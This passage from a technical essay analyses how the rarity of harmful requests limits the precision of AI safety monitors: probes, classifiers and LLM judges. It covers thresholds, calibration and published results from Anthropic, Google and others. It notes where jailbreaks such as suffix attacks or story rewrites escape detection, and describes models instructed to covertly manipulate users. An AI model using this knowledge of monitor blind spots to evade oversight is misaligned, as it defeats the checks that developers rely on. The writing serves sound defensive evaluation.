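| 0.1% | 1,000 | 797 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

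On a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, nearly every flag is correct. When one text in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer must read about 126 flags to find one harmful text. A benchmark study's reported precision therefore mostly reflects the share of harmful prompts the researchers included. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (Zhong, Hartman and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. Such studies must calculate precision from sensitivity, specificity and an outside estimate of prevalence.

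The rule is easier to use in odds. Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so a prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives:

odds that a flagged text is harmful = [π / (1 − π)] × [Se / FPR]

The last factor, the positive likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a harmful text than a harmless one, which here is 79.7. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds that a flagged text is harmful are 1/999 × 79.7 = 0.080, so the precision is 0.080/1.080 = 7.4%.

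This form also shows that lowering the false-positive rate can raise precision far more than raising sensitivity can. Raising sensitivity from 79.7% to 100%, with the false-positive rate still at 1%, increases the likelihood ratio only to 100. At a prevalence of 0.01%, precision then rises from 0.8% to 1.0%. Lowering the false-positive rate can increase the ratio without limit. For half the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the ratio must be 9,999, which at 79.7% sensitivity requires a false-positive rate of about one in 12,500 harmless texts.

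A likelihood ratio of 79.7 is an average over all flags, and a very high score is stronger evidence than one just above the threshold. Suppose 60% of harmful texts and 0.1% of harmless ones score above 0.99, while 19.7% and 0.9% score between the threshold and 0.99. The likelihood ratio is then 600 for the higher range and 22 for the lower one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 38% of the flags above 0.99 are correct, but only 2% of the others are. Reviewers who start with the highest scores will find most of the harmful texts early.

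For texts that the detector does not flag, the corresponding ratio is (1 − Se) / (1 − FPR) = 0.205. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 99.98% of unflagged texts are harmless, but this figure is high mainly because 99.9% of all texts are harmless.

### Mammograms and intrusion alarms

Low precision is normal in medical screening. *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman et al., 2017) covers about 1.7 million breast examinations in the United States. Sensitivity was 86.9% and specificity was 88.9%. Radiologists detected 5.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations, which implies that about 5.9 per 1,000 women had cancer. The likelihood ratio is 0.869/0.111 = 7.8, and Bayes' rule gives a precision of 4.4%, which matches the study's measured figure and means that about 22 of every 23 women called back did not have cancer.

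Breast screening programmes accept low precision because a positive mammogram leads to more tests, not straight to treatment. They also have an advantage over AI companies because most missed cancers come to light later, which lets them estimate both the prevalence of cancer and the sensitivity of screening.

Computer security is a closer comparison because the rare cases are attacks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a prevalence of 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1%, only 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather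 than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can do.

### One detector on three sets of dates

Researchers can rarely observe how precision changes with prevalence in real data, because they must know the truth about every case. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found an exception in the futures market. Their detector scanned the prices of US share-index futures for sudden moves and recorded each one as an economic announcement. Official calendars showed which announcements had actually taken place.

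| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 122 | 11 | 91% |
| 6th to 16th business day of each month | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 18% |

Using the average precision from the Federal Reserve meetings and the first Fridays to predict precision on the mid-month dates gives 95.5%, about five times the measured 18.3%. Bayes' rule predicts 17.7% for those dates.

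The detector mistakenly compared two-minute price moves with the normal variation over one second, so it fired on about 36% of ordinary periods. Testing on the Federal Reserve dates could not reveal this, because every date had an announcement and so no detection could be false. A probe validated only on attacks could likewise fire often on harmless inputs without anyone noticing.

The prediction of 17.7% makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Huang and colleagues used the sensitivity they had measured on the mid-month dates themselves. Their counts imply a sensitivity of about 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and 66% on the mid-month ones, which is a spectrum effect. With the Federal Reserve sensitivity, Bayes' rule would have predicted 23%, which is less accurate but still far better than carrying over the precision from the Federal Reserve dates.

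The paper mainly concerns datasets made up of the items a detector accepted. AI companies might build one by saving every flagged conversation as an example of harm. With the detector in the first table and a prevalence of 0.1%, 93% of the saved conversations would be harmless, and a probe trained on them would learn to repeat the detector's false alarms.

### Hidden intentions at low prevalence

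*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to language models that judge other models' answers. The target condition was a hidden intention, meaning a covert attempt to steer the user, such as undisclosed advertising or a false claim that most people agree. The researchers instructed two small models to behave this way on certain topics and normally on others, which produced 4,000 answers, half of them manipulative. The judges then had to say whether an answer contained any hidden intention, without a list of the possible kinds.

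The sensitivity and false-positive rate below are the study's averages over ten kinds of manipulation. The other columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

| Judge | Sensitivity | FPR | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 4.2 | 81% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 7.3 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
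| o3 | 48% | 3% | 16 | 94% | 14% | 1.6% |

None of these judges would be usable alone if manipulation were rare. Telling the judge which kind of manipulation to look for helped, but GPT-4.1 still had a false-positive rate of 10%.

The study reports that, on its balanced sample, GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1 score than GPT-4.1, and o3 had a much lower one. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number. At a prevalence of 1%, o3's F1 would be about 0.22 and GPT-4.1's about 0.08, reversing their order. A developer who picks a detector by its F1 on a balanced benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one for live traffic.

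Srivastav and colleagues calculated their low-prevalence figures rather than measuring them on traffic where manipulation was rare. The calculation assumes that ordinary answers would cause false alarms as often as the unmanipulated answers in the experiment, which may be too pessimistic. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been correct, because an answer could contain a different kind of manipulation from the one in its label. But the manipulation in the experiment was blatant and confined to a single answer, so the judges would probably miss more of it in practice. The study did not test activation probes, but it did test simple classifiers trained on numerical summaries of the text. For several kinds of manipulation, their F1 fell below 0.15 when the topic changed.

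### How common are harmful requests?

Bayes' rule needs a prevalence, and for requests about weapons or cyberattacks there is no good public figure. The available estimates count other things.

Many researchers use WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares it with LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected from a website for trying out chatbots, and with a new collection of conversations that users posted through public links. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a larger release, WildChat-4.8M. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from a week in December 2025, looking for conversations that could undermine users' judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in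 sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis.

| Traffic | Unit | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | User's turn | Flags from OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | User's turn | Flags from the same tool | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | User's turn | Flags from the same tool | 2.9% |
| WildChat-4.8M | Conversation | Conversations removed as toxic | 32% |
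| Claude.ai | Conversation | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Claude.ai | Conversation | Severe vulnerability of the user | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT | Message | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| ChatGPT | Message | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% |

The first three figures are flag rates for many kinds of offensive or sensitive language, and nobody has confirmed the flags. The rates also depend on the tool. Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, flagged 4.1% of the user turns in ShareChat, compared with 2.9% for OpenAI's tool. Detoxify also flagged Claude's answers more often than Grok's, while OpenAI's tool did the reverse.

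The 32% for WildChat-4.8M is an even less suitable estimate of prevalence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period and used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity. The user-simulator study removed about three-quarters of its remaining English conversations because they contained frequently repeated phrases. A few automated scripts could therefore account for much of the toxic share.

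The Claude.ai and ChatGPT figures concern users at risk, not users who want to do harm, but they are useful examples of how rare a specific, serious condition can be on a large service. The figures also depend on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users, three times the share of messages in the table, although the message figure also includes implicit signs. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly. It also notes that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

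AI companies' threat reports do not measure how common harmful requests are. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, but that count cannot be converted into a share of requests, and it leaves out anyone the company did not catch. Until better estimates exist, a developer can calculate precision at several plausible prevalences, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and check whether the detector would be acceptable at all of them.

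### What a flag rate reveals

Companies publish flag rates more often than prevalences because counting flags requires no labels. The flag rate f is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms, as a share of all traffic:

f = π · Se + (1 − π) · FPR

A detector's flag rate, the share of all texts it flags, is a weighted average of its sensitivity and its false-positive rate, so it lies between them. If a detector flags harmful texts more often than harmless ones, its false-positive rate cannot be higher than its flag rate. But the flag rate alone gives no information about precision.

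The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 is an example. It means 500 flags per million queries. All of these situations would produce it:

| Harmful queries per million | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False alarms | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 500 | 0.05% | 0% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 420 | 0.042% | 16% |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 | 0.01% | 80% |
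| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The paper does not report how many of the refused queries were harmful. Anthropic's summary treats the 0.05% refusal rate as a false-positive rate, which matches only the first row. The refusal rate fits the last row equally well, in which the system misses 9,500 harmful queries in every million. The 0.05% is also a rate for the whole system. The probe that screens the traffic passed about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, so the probe's own false-positive rate could be as high as 5.5%.

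The same paper gives two very different figures for Anthropic's earlier system. In the text, the new rate of 0.05% compares with 0.38%, a fall of 87%. In a table, the earlier system's rate is 0.073%, and the fall is only 32%. The two figures come from different measurements:

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The original study of the earlier system | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' own version of it |
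| Target | Chemical weapons | All CBRN weapons |
| Traffic | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Live queries in the first week after deployment |
| What it counts | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model | Share of queries that the classifiers refused |

The original study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), found an increase of 0.38% in 5,000 conversations, which is 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its summary of the study that this increase was not statistically significant. The 0.073% is the better comparison for the 0.05% because both measure the same thing. Two intermediate designs in the same table refused fewer queries than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

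A flag rate depends on both the detector's settings and the traffic. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and nobody concluded that 44% of it was harmful. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions with Claude Fable 5 ran without the system switching to a weaker model. Up to 5% of sessions therefore contained a flag, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably benign.

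Comparing two detectors on the same traffic can put an upper limit on the precision of one of them without labels. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten classifier reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. If the new classifier still catches every harmful request that the old one caught, no more than about 15% of the old flags can have been correct. That condition may not fully hold, because Anthropic writes only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content.

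### Estimating prevalence from flags

If a company knows its detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, it can try to work backwards from the flag rate to the prevalence. Rearranging the formula for f gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator again, with the detector in place of the reference standard:

f = FPR + π · (Se − FPR)

π = (f − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so small errors in the reference's specificity caused large errors in the earlier estimate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector with a sensitivity of 79.7% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a flag rate of 1.079%, only 0.079 percentage points above its false-positive rate.

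Suppose the company measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 harmless texts and found 100 false alarms. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Putting those limits into the formula gives prevalences of 0.35% and −0.15%, so the company cannot tell whether the traffic contains any harm. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate less. If the true sensitivity were 60%, the correct estimate would be 0.13% instead of 0.1%.

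More data would reduce the uncertainty, but the amount needed is impractical. The uncertainty in the estimated prevalence is roughly the uncertainty in the false-positive rate divided by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, the company would need about 1.5 million known harmless texts. Experts could achieve the same accuracy without the detector by labelling a random sample of about 96,000 texts.

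Even a perfectly measured false-positive rate can go out of date when the mix of harmless traffic changes. With the error rates of the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, raising the share of security questions in harmless traffic from 0% to 1% increases the false-positive rate from 0.70% to 0.76%. A company that still used 0.70% would mistake the extra flags for a rise in prevalence of about 0.07 percentage points. The estimator works much better for common conditions, because an error of that size hardly matters when the prevalence is 20%.

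A more reliable method is to label samples of the company's own traffic. Zhong and colleagues use an identity that requires no false-positive rate from another study:

π = f × precision + (1 − f) × (share of unflagged texts that are harmful)

In the example, harmful texts that the detector flags make up 1.079% × 7.4% = 0.08% of all texts, and harmful texts that it misses make up another 0.02%. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen flagged texts gives a fair estimate of precision. The share of unflagged texts that are harmful is much harder to measure, because only about one in 4,900 is.

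## Choosing the threshold

The precision figures above are for a fixed sensitivity and false-positive rate, but both depend on the threshold the developer chooses. That choice requires a judgment, which no formula can supply, about how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more attack. The usual rules for choosing a threshold all imply an answer, but most don't make it explicit.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

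AUROC cannot be used to choose a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, doubling every score leaves AUROC unchanged but doubles the threshold that gives a particular false-positive rate. AUROC also cannot show that any acceptable threshold exists.

Llorente-Saguer provides the clearest evidence on probes. The study covers 12 small models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family has a raw version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. For each model, Llorente-Saguer tried six ways of finding a direction in the activations. Three of them learned from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples:

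- **Difference of averages:** the average harmful activations minus the average harmless ones.
- **Optimised direction:** the same difference, then adjusted step by step to increase a smooth approximation of AUROC.
- **Optimised angle:** a similar adjustment, but the score is the angle between a prompt's activations and the direction.

The other three used no harmful examples. They were the direction in which harmless prompts vary most, the average direction of harmless prompts, and a random direction. The table gives averages over the 12 models, except in the last row, which gives the highest result for any model.

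| Method | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Optimised angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Best result without harmful examples | 0.77 | 8% |

The top two methods differ by only 0.007 in AUROC, but the optimised direction catches 91 more attacks in every thousand. Removing refusal from Qwen2.5 lowered the optimised direction's AUROC only from 0.988 to 0.981, but lowered its sensitivity from 83% to 72%. The 72% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 84%, while the interval for the corresponding AUROC runs only from 0.975 to 0.986. A study can therefore measure AUROC precisely and still provide little information about how the probe performs at a usable threshold.

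Larger detectors have the same problem. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 on these prompts but caught only 30% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3 caught 93% and WildGuard caught 99.6%. ShieldGemma's result depends heavily on the harmless prompts. It caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones all came from Alpaca, but 15% to 31% when they all came from XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous. "TPR at 1% FPR" therefore means little unless the study specifies which harmless prompts it used.

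A small change in the threshold can also change sensitivity sharply. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including a linear probe, on 12 families of jailbreaks. One detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on a family of attacks that add a suffix to the request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks scored just below the stricter threshold.

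AUROC and sensitivity can move in opposite directions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a refusal-predicting probe to perform well specifically at false-positive rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but sensitivity at a threshold meant to give a 10% false-positive rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a version aimed at a 5% rate failed, with sensitivity falling from 72% to 57%.

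### Youden's index

Medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = sensitivity − FPR

An invented probe shows how this works. The last two columns assume a million texts, of which 0.1% are harmful.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | FPR | J | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
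| Very strict | 40% | 0.05% | 0.40 | 600 | 500 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.3% | 0.70 | 300 | 2,997 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 0.79 | 200 | 9,990 |
| Loose | 92% | 5% | 0.87 | 80 | 49,950 |
| Very loose | 97% | 15% | 0.82 | 30 | 149,850 |

The loose threshold has the highest index, but fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. It catches 120 more harmful texts than the medium threshold but adds 39,960 false alarms, or 333 for each additional harmful text caught.

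Youden's J gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of the false-positive rate. In this traffic, one point of sensitivity is 10 harmful texts and one point of the false-positive rate is 9,990 harmless texts. Maximising J therefore makes sense only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 50%, the same rule would imply that the two errors are equally bad. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects to the index because the relative weight it gives the two errors changes with prevalence and may not match anyone's preferences. A recent study of memory tests, *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, calls the index "rarely aligned with real-world clinical or research needs".

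### A fixed false-positive rate or a fixed workload

Most probe studies fix the false-positive rate. The developer scores a set of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 1%, score above it. This method requires no harmful examples and no estimate of prevalence, but it assumes that the harmless texts resemble those the probe will score in use.

This rule also implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the invented probe, 1% corresponds to the medium threshold, which is the best of the five only if a miss is between 70 and 333 times as bad as a false alarm. If prevalence were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the range would be about 700 to 3,333. Two services that both use 1% by convention may therefore be making very different judgements about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

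The developer can also fix the workload. If reviewers can read 10,790 texts out of every million, the developer sets the threshold so that they receive the 10,790 with the highest scores. This requires no labels, and reviewers never receive more texts than they can read. In the example, this again gives the medium threshold, which flags 800 harmful texts and 9,990 harmless ones.

If the review workload is fixed, the probe misses a larger share of attacks when attacks become more common. If prevalence rises from 0.1% to 1%, the medium threshold would flag 17,900 texts. The developer would have to raise the threshold to keep the workload fixed, and sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 71%. A developer who weighed the harm from missed attacks against the cost of review would instead lower the threshold and hire more reviewers.

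The Parkinson's study describes a special case, the cut-off at which the share of people flagged equals the prevalence. False positives and misses are then equal in number, so the number of people flagged is a good estimate of how many have the condition. The study advises against using this cut-off for screening. The invented probe would catch only 41% of harmful texts with it.

### Minimum expected cost

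A developer can instead state the costs openly. If C_miss is the cost of a miss and C_alarm the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per text is:

cost = π · (1 − Se) · C_miss + (1 − π) · FPR · C_alarm

Lowering the threshold a little raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. It is worthwhile as long as the reduction in the cost of misses exceeds the increase in the cost of false alarms. The two balance where the slope of the ROC curve is:

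slope = [(1 − π) / π] × [C_alarm / C_miss]

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the best choice for the invented probe depends strongly on the costs:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Required slope | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | Flag nothing |
| 10 | 99.9 | Strict |
| 100 | 9.99 | Medium |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | Loose |

The required slope also rises as harm becomes rarer. If harm is a tenth as common and each kind of error is just as serious, the curve has to be ten times as steep at the threshold, so the threshold must be stricter.

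Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even though nobody knows how much harm a miss does. Most misses on a chatbot do little damage, because the user is idle or incompetent or could have found the answer elsewhere, but a few could contribute to a disaster. The harm of a false alarm depends on what happens next. It may take up a few seconds of a reviewer's time, or a customer may lose access to the service. The developer can use the formula in reverse to find the ratio that a threshold implies, and then ask whether that ratio is defensible.

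### The weights behind Google's threshold

Kramár and colleagues published enough detail to do this for their probes. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on traffic unrelated to security, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, and 5 for missed attacks. They explain that the probe should almost never flag unrelated prompts, while an occasional flag on a security question is acceptable.

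The validation data contained only unrelated harmless prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold. The researchers were in effect minimising:

50 × FPR + 5 × (1 − Se)

The minimum lies where the slope of the ROC curve is 50/5 = 10. Setting this equal to the slope in the cost formula gives:

C_miss / C_alarm = (1 − π) / (10π)

The weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors, so the relative importance of a single miss and a single false alarm depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. A false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss only if half of the traffic is harmful. At realistic prevalences, a miss counts far more than a false alarm. The last column shows the result for an earlier version of the weights, in which misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5.

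| Prevalence | Cost of a miss in false alarms, weights 50 and 5 | Weights 50 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 200 |

Kramár and colleagues do not report the prevalence of attacks on Gemini, so readers cannot tell which row applies. A ratio of 100 or even 1,000 seems reasonable if a false alarm only leads to a second check. Such a ratio would be harder to defend if every flag blocked a user.

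The researchers changed the weights once, because the earlier version led to very high miss rates. An appendix gives the results for both versions. For the probe design they selected, the results were:

| Test set | Weights 50 and 5 | Weights 50 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False alarms: security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| False alarms: conversations about security | 11.5% | 1.6% |
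| Misses: short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Misses: conversations that turn malicious | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Misses: attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% |

Which kind of detector had the lower error also depended on the weights. Under the final weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted test error than the selected probe, 2.04% against 2.64%. Under the earlier weights, the probe had the lower error, 0.88% against 1.32%. Flash answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust, so its unweighted error rates stayed the same.

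These comparisons include the weight of 2 for security questions, but the effect of that weight depends on how common such questions are. If they make up 1% of harmless traffic, a false alarm on a security question counts about four times as much as one on an unrelated prompt. It counts for less only when security questions exceed about 4% of harmless traffic. Developers who weight error rates by type should therefore convert them to weights per text before deciding whether they are sensible.

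### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule has an equivalent form for a single text. If p is the probability that the text is harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when p exceeds a threshold probability:

p_t = C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medicine, where a doctor should treat a patient when the expected benefit of treating a sick person exceeds the expected harm of treating a healthy one. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold p_t is 1%. Prevalence isn't a separate term in the rule because the probability p already accounts for it.

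To use this rule directly, the developer needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 1% of the texts with a score of 0.01 are harmful. Probe scores usually fail this test because developers train on far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. Converting a score from the training prevalence π₀ to the actual prevalence π requires multiplying its odds by a constant:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

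Suppose that half of the training examples were harmful and that the scores were calibrated on that mix. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is harmful. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds for the same score fall to 9 to 999, which is a 0.9% chance. A text at this prevalence needs a score of 0.910 to have a 1% chance of being harmful, and 0.999 to have a 50% chance.

This correction deals only with prevalence. If the real texts are also harder or easier than the training examples, the developer has to refit the scores on labelled traffic, for instance with a second sigmoid function:

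p = σ(a · s + c)

Here, s is the probe's raw score, and a and c are numbers fitted to the labelled cases. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used sigmoid calibration for a model that predicts bleeding after throat surgery. A harm probe's high scores matter most, but they are hard to calibrate because a random sample of traffic contains few harmful texts.

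If a is positive, calibration doesn't change the order of the texts, so it doesn't affect AUROC or which texts the probe flags at a fixed false-positive rate or workload. A developer who sets the threshold by false-positive rate or workload can therefore leave the scores uncalibrated.

### Decision curves

When people disagree about costs, a study can show how a detector performs over a range of them. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula for its central measure, net benefit:

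net benefit = Se · π − FPR · (1 − π) · w, where w = p_t / (1 − p_t)

Net benefit is the number of correct flags per text minus the number of false alarms per text multiplied by a weight w. This weight is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of a correct flag, so at a p_t of 1%, 99 false alarms cancel out one correct flag. A decision curve plots net benefit against p_t and compares the test with treating everyone and treating no one.

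Probe A is the invented probe from earlier, with an AUROC of 0.97. Probe B has a higher AUROC, 0.98, but is less sensitive at low false-positive rates. Both have calibrated scores, and prevalence is 0.1%.

| p_t | Probe A: Se, FPR | Probe B: Se, FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 92%, 5% | 98%, 5% |
| 1% | 80%, 1% | 60%, 1% |
| 10% | 70%, 0.3% | 20%, 0.1% |

The net benefit per million texts is then:

| p_t | Probe A | Probe B | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
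|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 820 | 880 | −1,002 | 0 |
| 1% | 699 | 499 | −9,091 | 0 |
| 10% | 367 | 89 | −110,000 | 0 |

At a p_t of 1%, Probe A is as useful as a detector that catches 699 of the 1,000 harmful texts and raises no false alarms. Probe B is better only at 0.2%, where a reviewer would willingly read 500 texts to find one harmful one. That threshold might suit an automatic check that uses little compute. For suspending accounts, where p_t should be much higher, Probe A is clearly better, even though Probe B has the higher AUROC. Flagging everything is better than flagging nothing only when p_t is below the prevalence.

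Critics object that the method depends on quantities nobody can measure. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce and notes that the profit and loss in it are unknown in most applications. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the threshold probability as subjective, varying between doctors and between patients. Plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds helps, but someone still has to choose the range. The throat surgery study used thresholds of 5% to 20% because these were above the usual bleeding rate but low enough that ignoring the risk might still be reasonable.

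Poor calibration also affects net benefit, because a miscalibrated model flags too many or too few people at a given p_t. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, one of which had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor couldn't choose between them from AUROC or calibration alone, but net benefit accounts for both.

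When applied to probes, the formula gives every harmful text the same value, so catching a request for a weapon counts no more than catching a request for a phishing email. A developer can draw separate curves for different kinds of harm, but each curve requires the prevalence of that kind of harm, which is rarely available.

### Thresholds set on other people's conversations

A threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only if the texts used to set it resemble the traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. The three systems with thresholds of this kind refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of live queries, as noted above. (One of them has two stages, and the researchers set only the second stage's threshold this way.)

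These errors mean that users get fewer refusals than intended, perhaps because WildChat contains more offensive and suspicious material than Claude's traffic. But a company willing to refuse 0.1% of queries could have lowered the thresholds and caught more attacks.

Moving a threshold from curated prompts to real users' prompts is riskier. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, then applied them to two collections of user conversations. The linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 15% to 26% of those from WildChat, depending on the language model. Chance can't explain most of this increase, because a threshold set for 5% on 200 prompts would rarely have a true rate above about 9%. Some of the probe's harmless training examples also came from Dolly, so the prompts used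 to set the thresholds probably had unusually low scores.

The excess false alarms had made the probe look better at catching attacks:

| Threshold set on | Intended FPR | Attacks caught, average over 12 families |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 5% | 77–95% |
| ToxicChat | 5% | 40–71% |
| ToxicChat | 1% | 19–42% |

The ranges cover four language models, and the probe's average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.95 throughout. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations worked imperfectly on the other, but better than thresholds set on Dolly's curated instructions. A developer without user traffic can therefore reasonably start with public chat data, but not with curated instructions.

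A threshold that produces no false alarms in one test may produce them on new material. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a detector based on text similarity, with a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies. After changes to the wording of the tasks and the format of the source documents, the same threshold flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of another's.

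### Fixing the threshold before the test

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the test results will tend to choose one that happened to work well on those cases. Suppose a team wants a 1% false-positive rate and has 100 harmless test prompts. It sets the threshold at the second-highest score, so that exactly one prompt is above it. On average, about 2% (2/101) of new harmless prompts from the same source will score above that threshold. The bias shrinks with more prompts. Llorente-Saguer also used the test set's harmless prompts to find the 1% threshold, but with 750 of them, the average bias is negligible. The threshold still might not give a 1% rate on other prompts.

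Other choices can cause the same optimism. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined the scores of a probe and a larger classifier, using weights they chose on the test set. The effect was probably small, since they report that equal weights were nearly as good. Kramár and colleagues varied the thresholds of their combined system and plotted the results on test data. They argue that this is not a problem because they varied only one parameter, but the best point on the curve is still likely to look somewhat better than it would on new data.

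The safeguard is to fix everything in advance, including the layer, the pooling rule, the threshold and the lowest acceptable sensitivity, and then run the test once. Gao did this with an agent that sometimes encounters malicious instructions hidden in the output of its software tools. The probes had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task.

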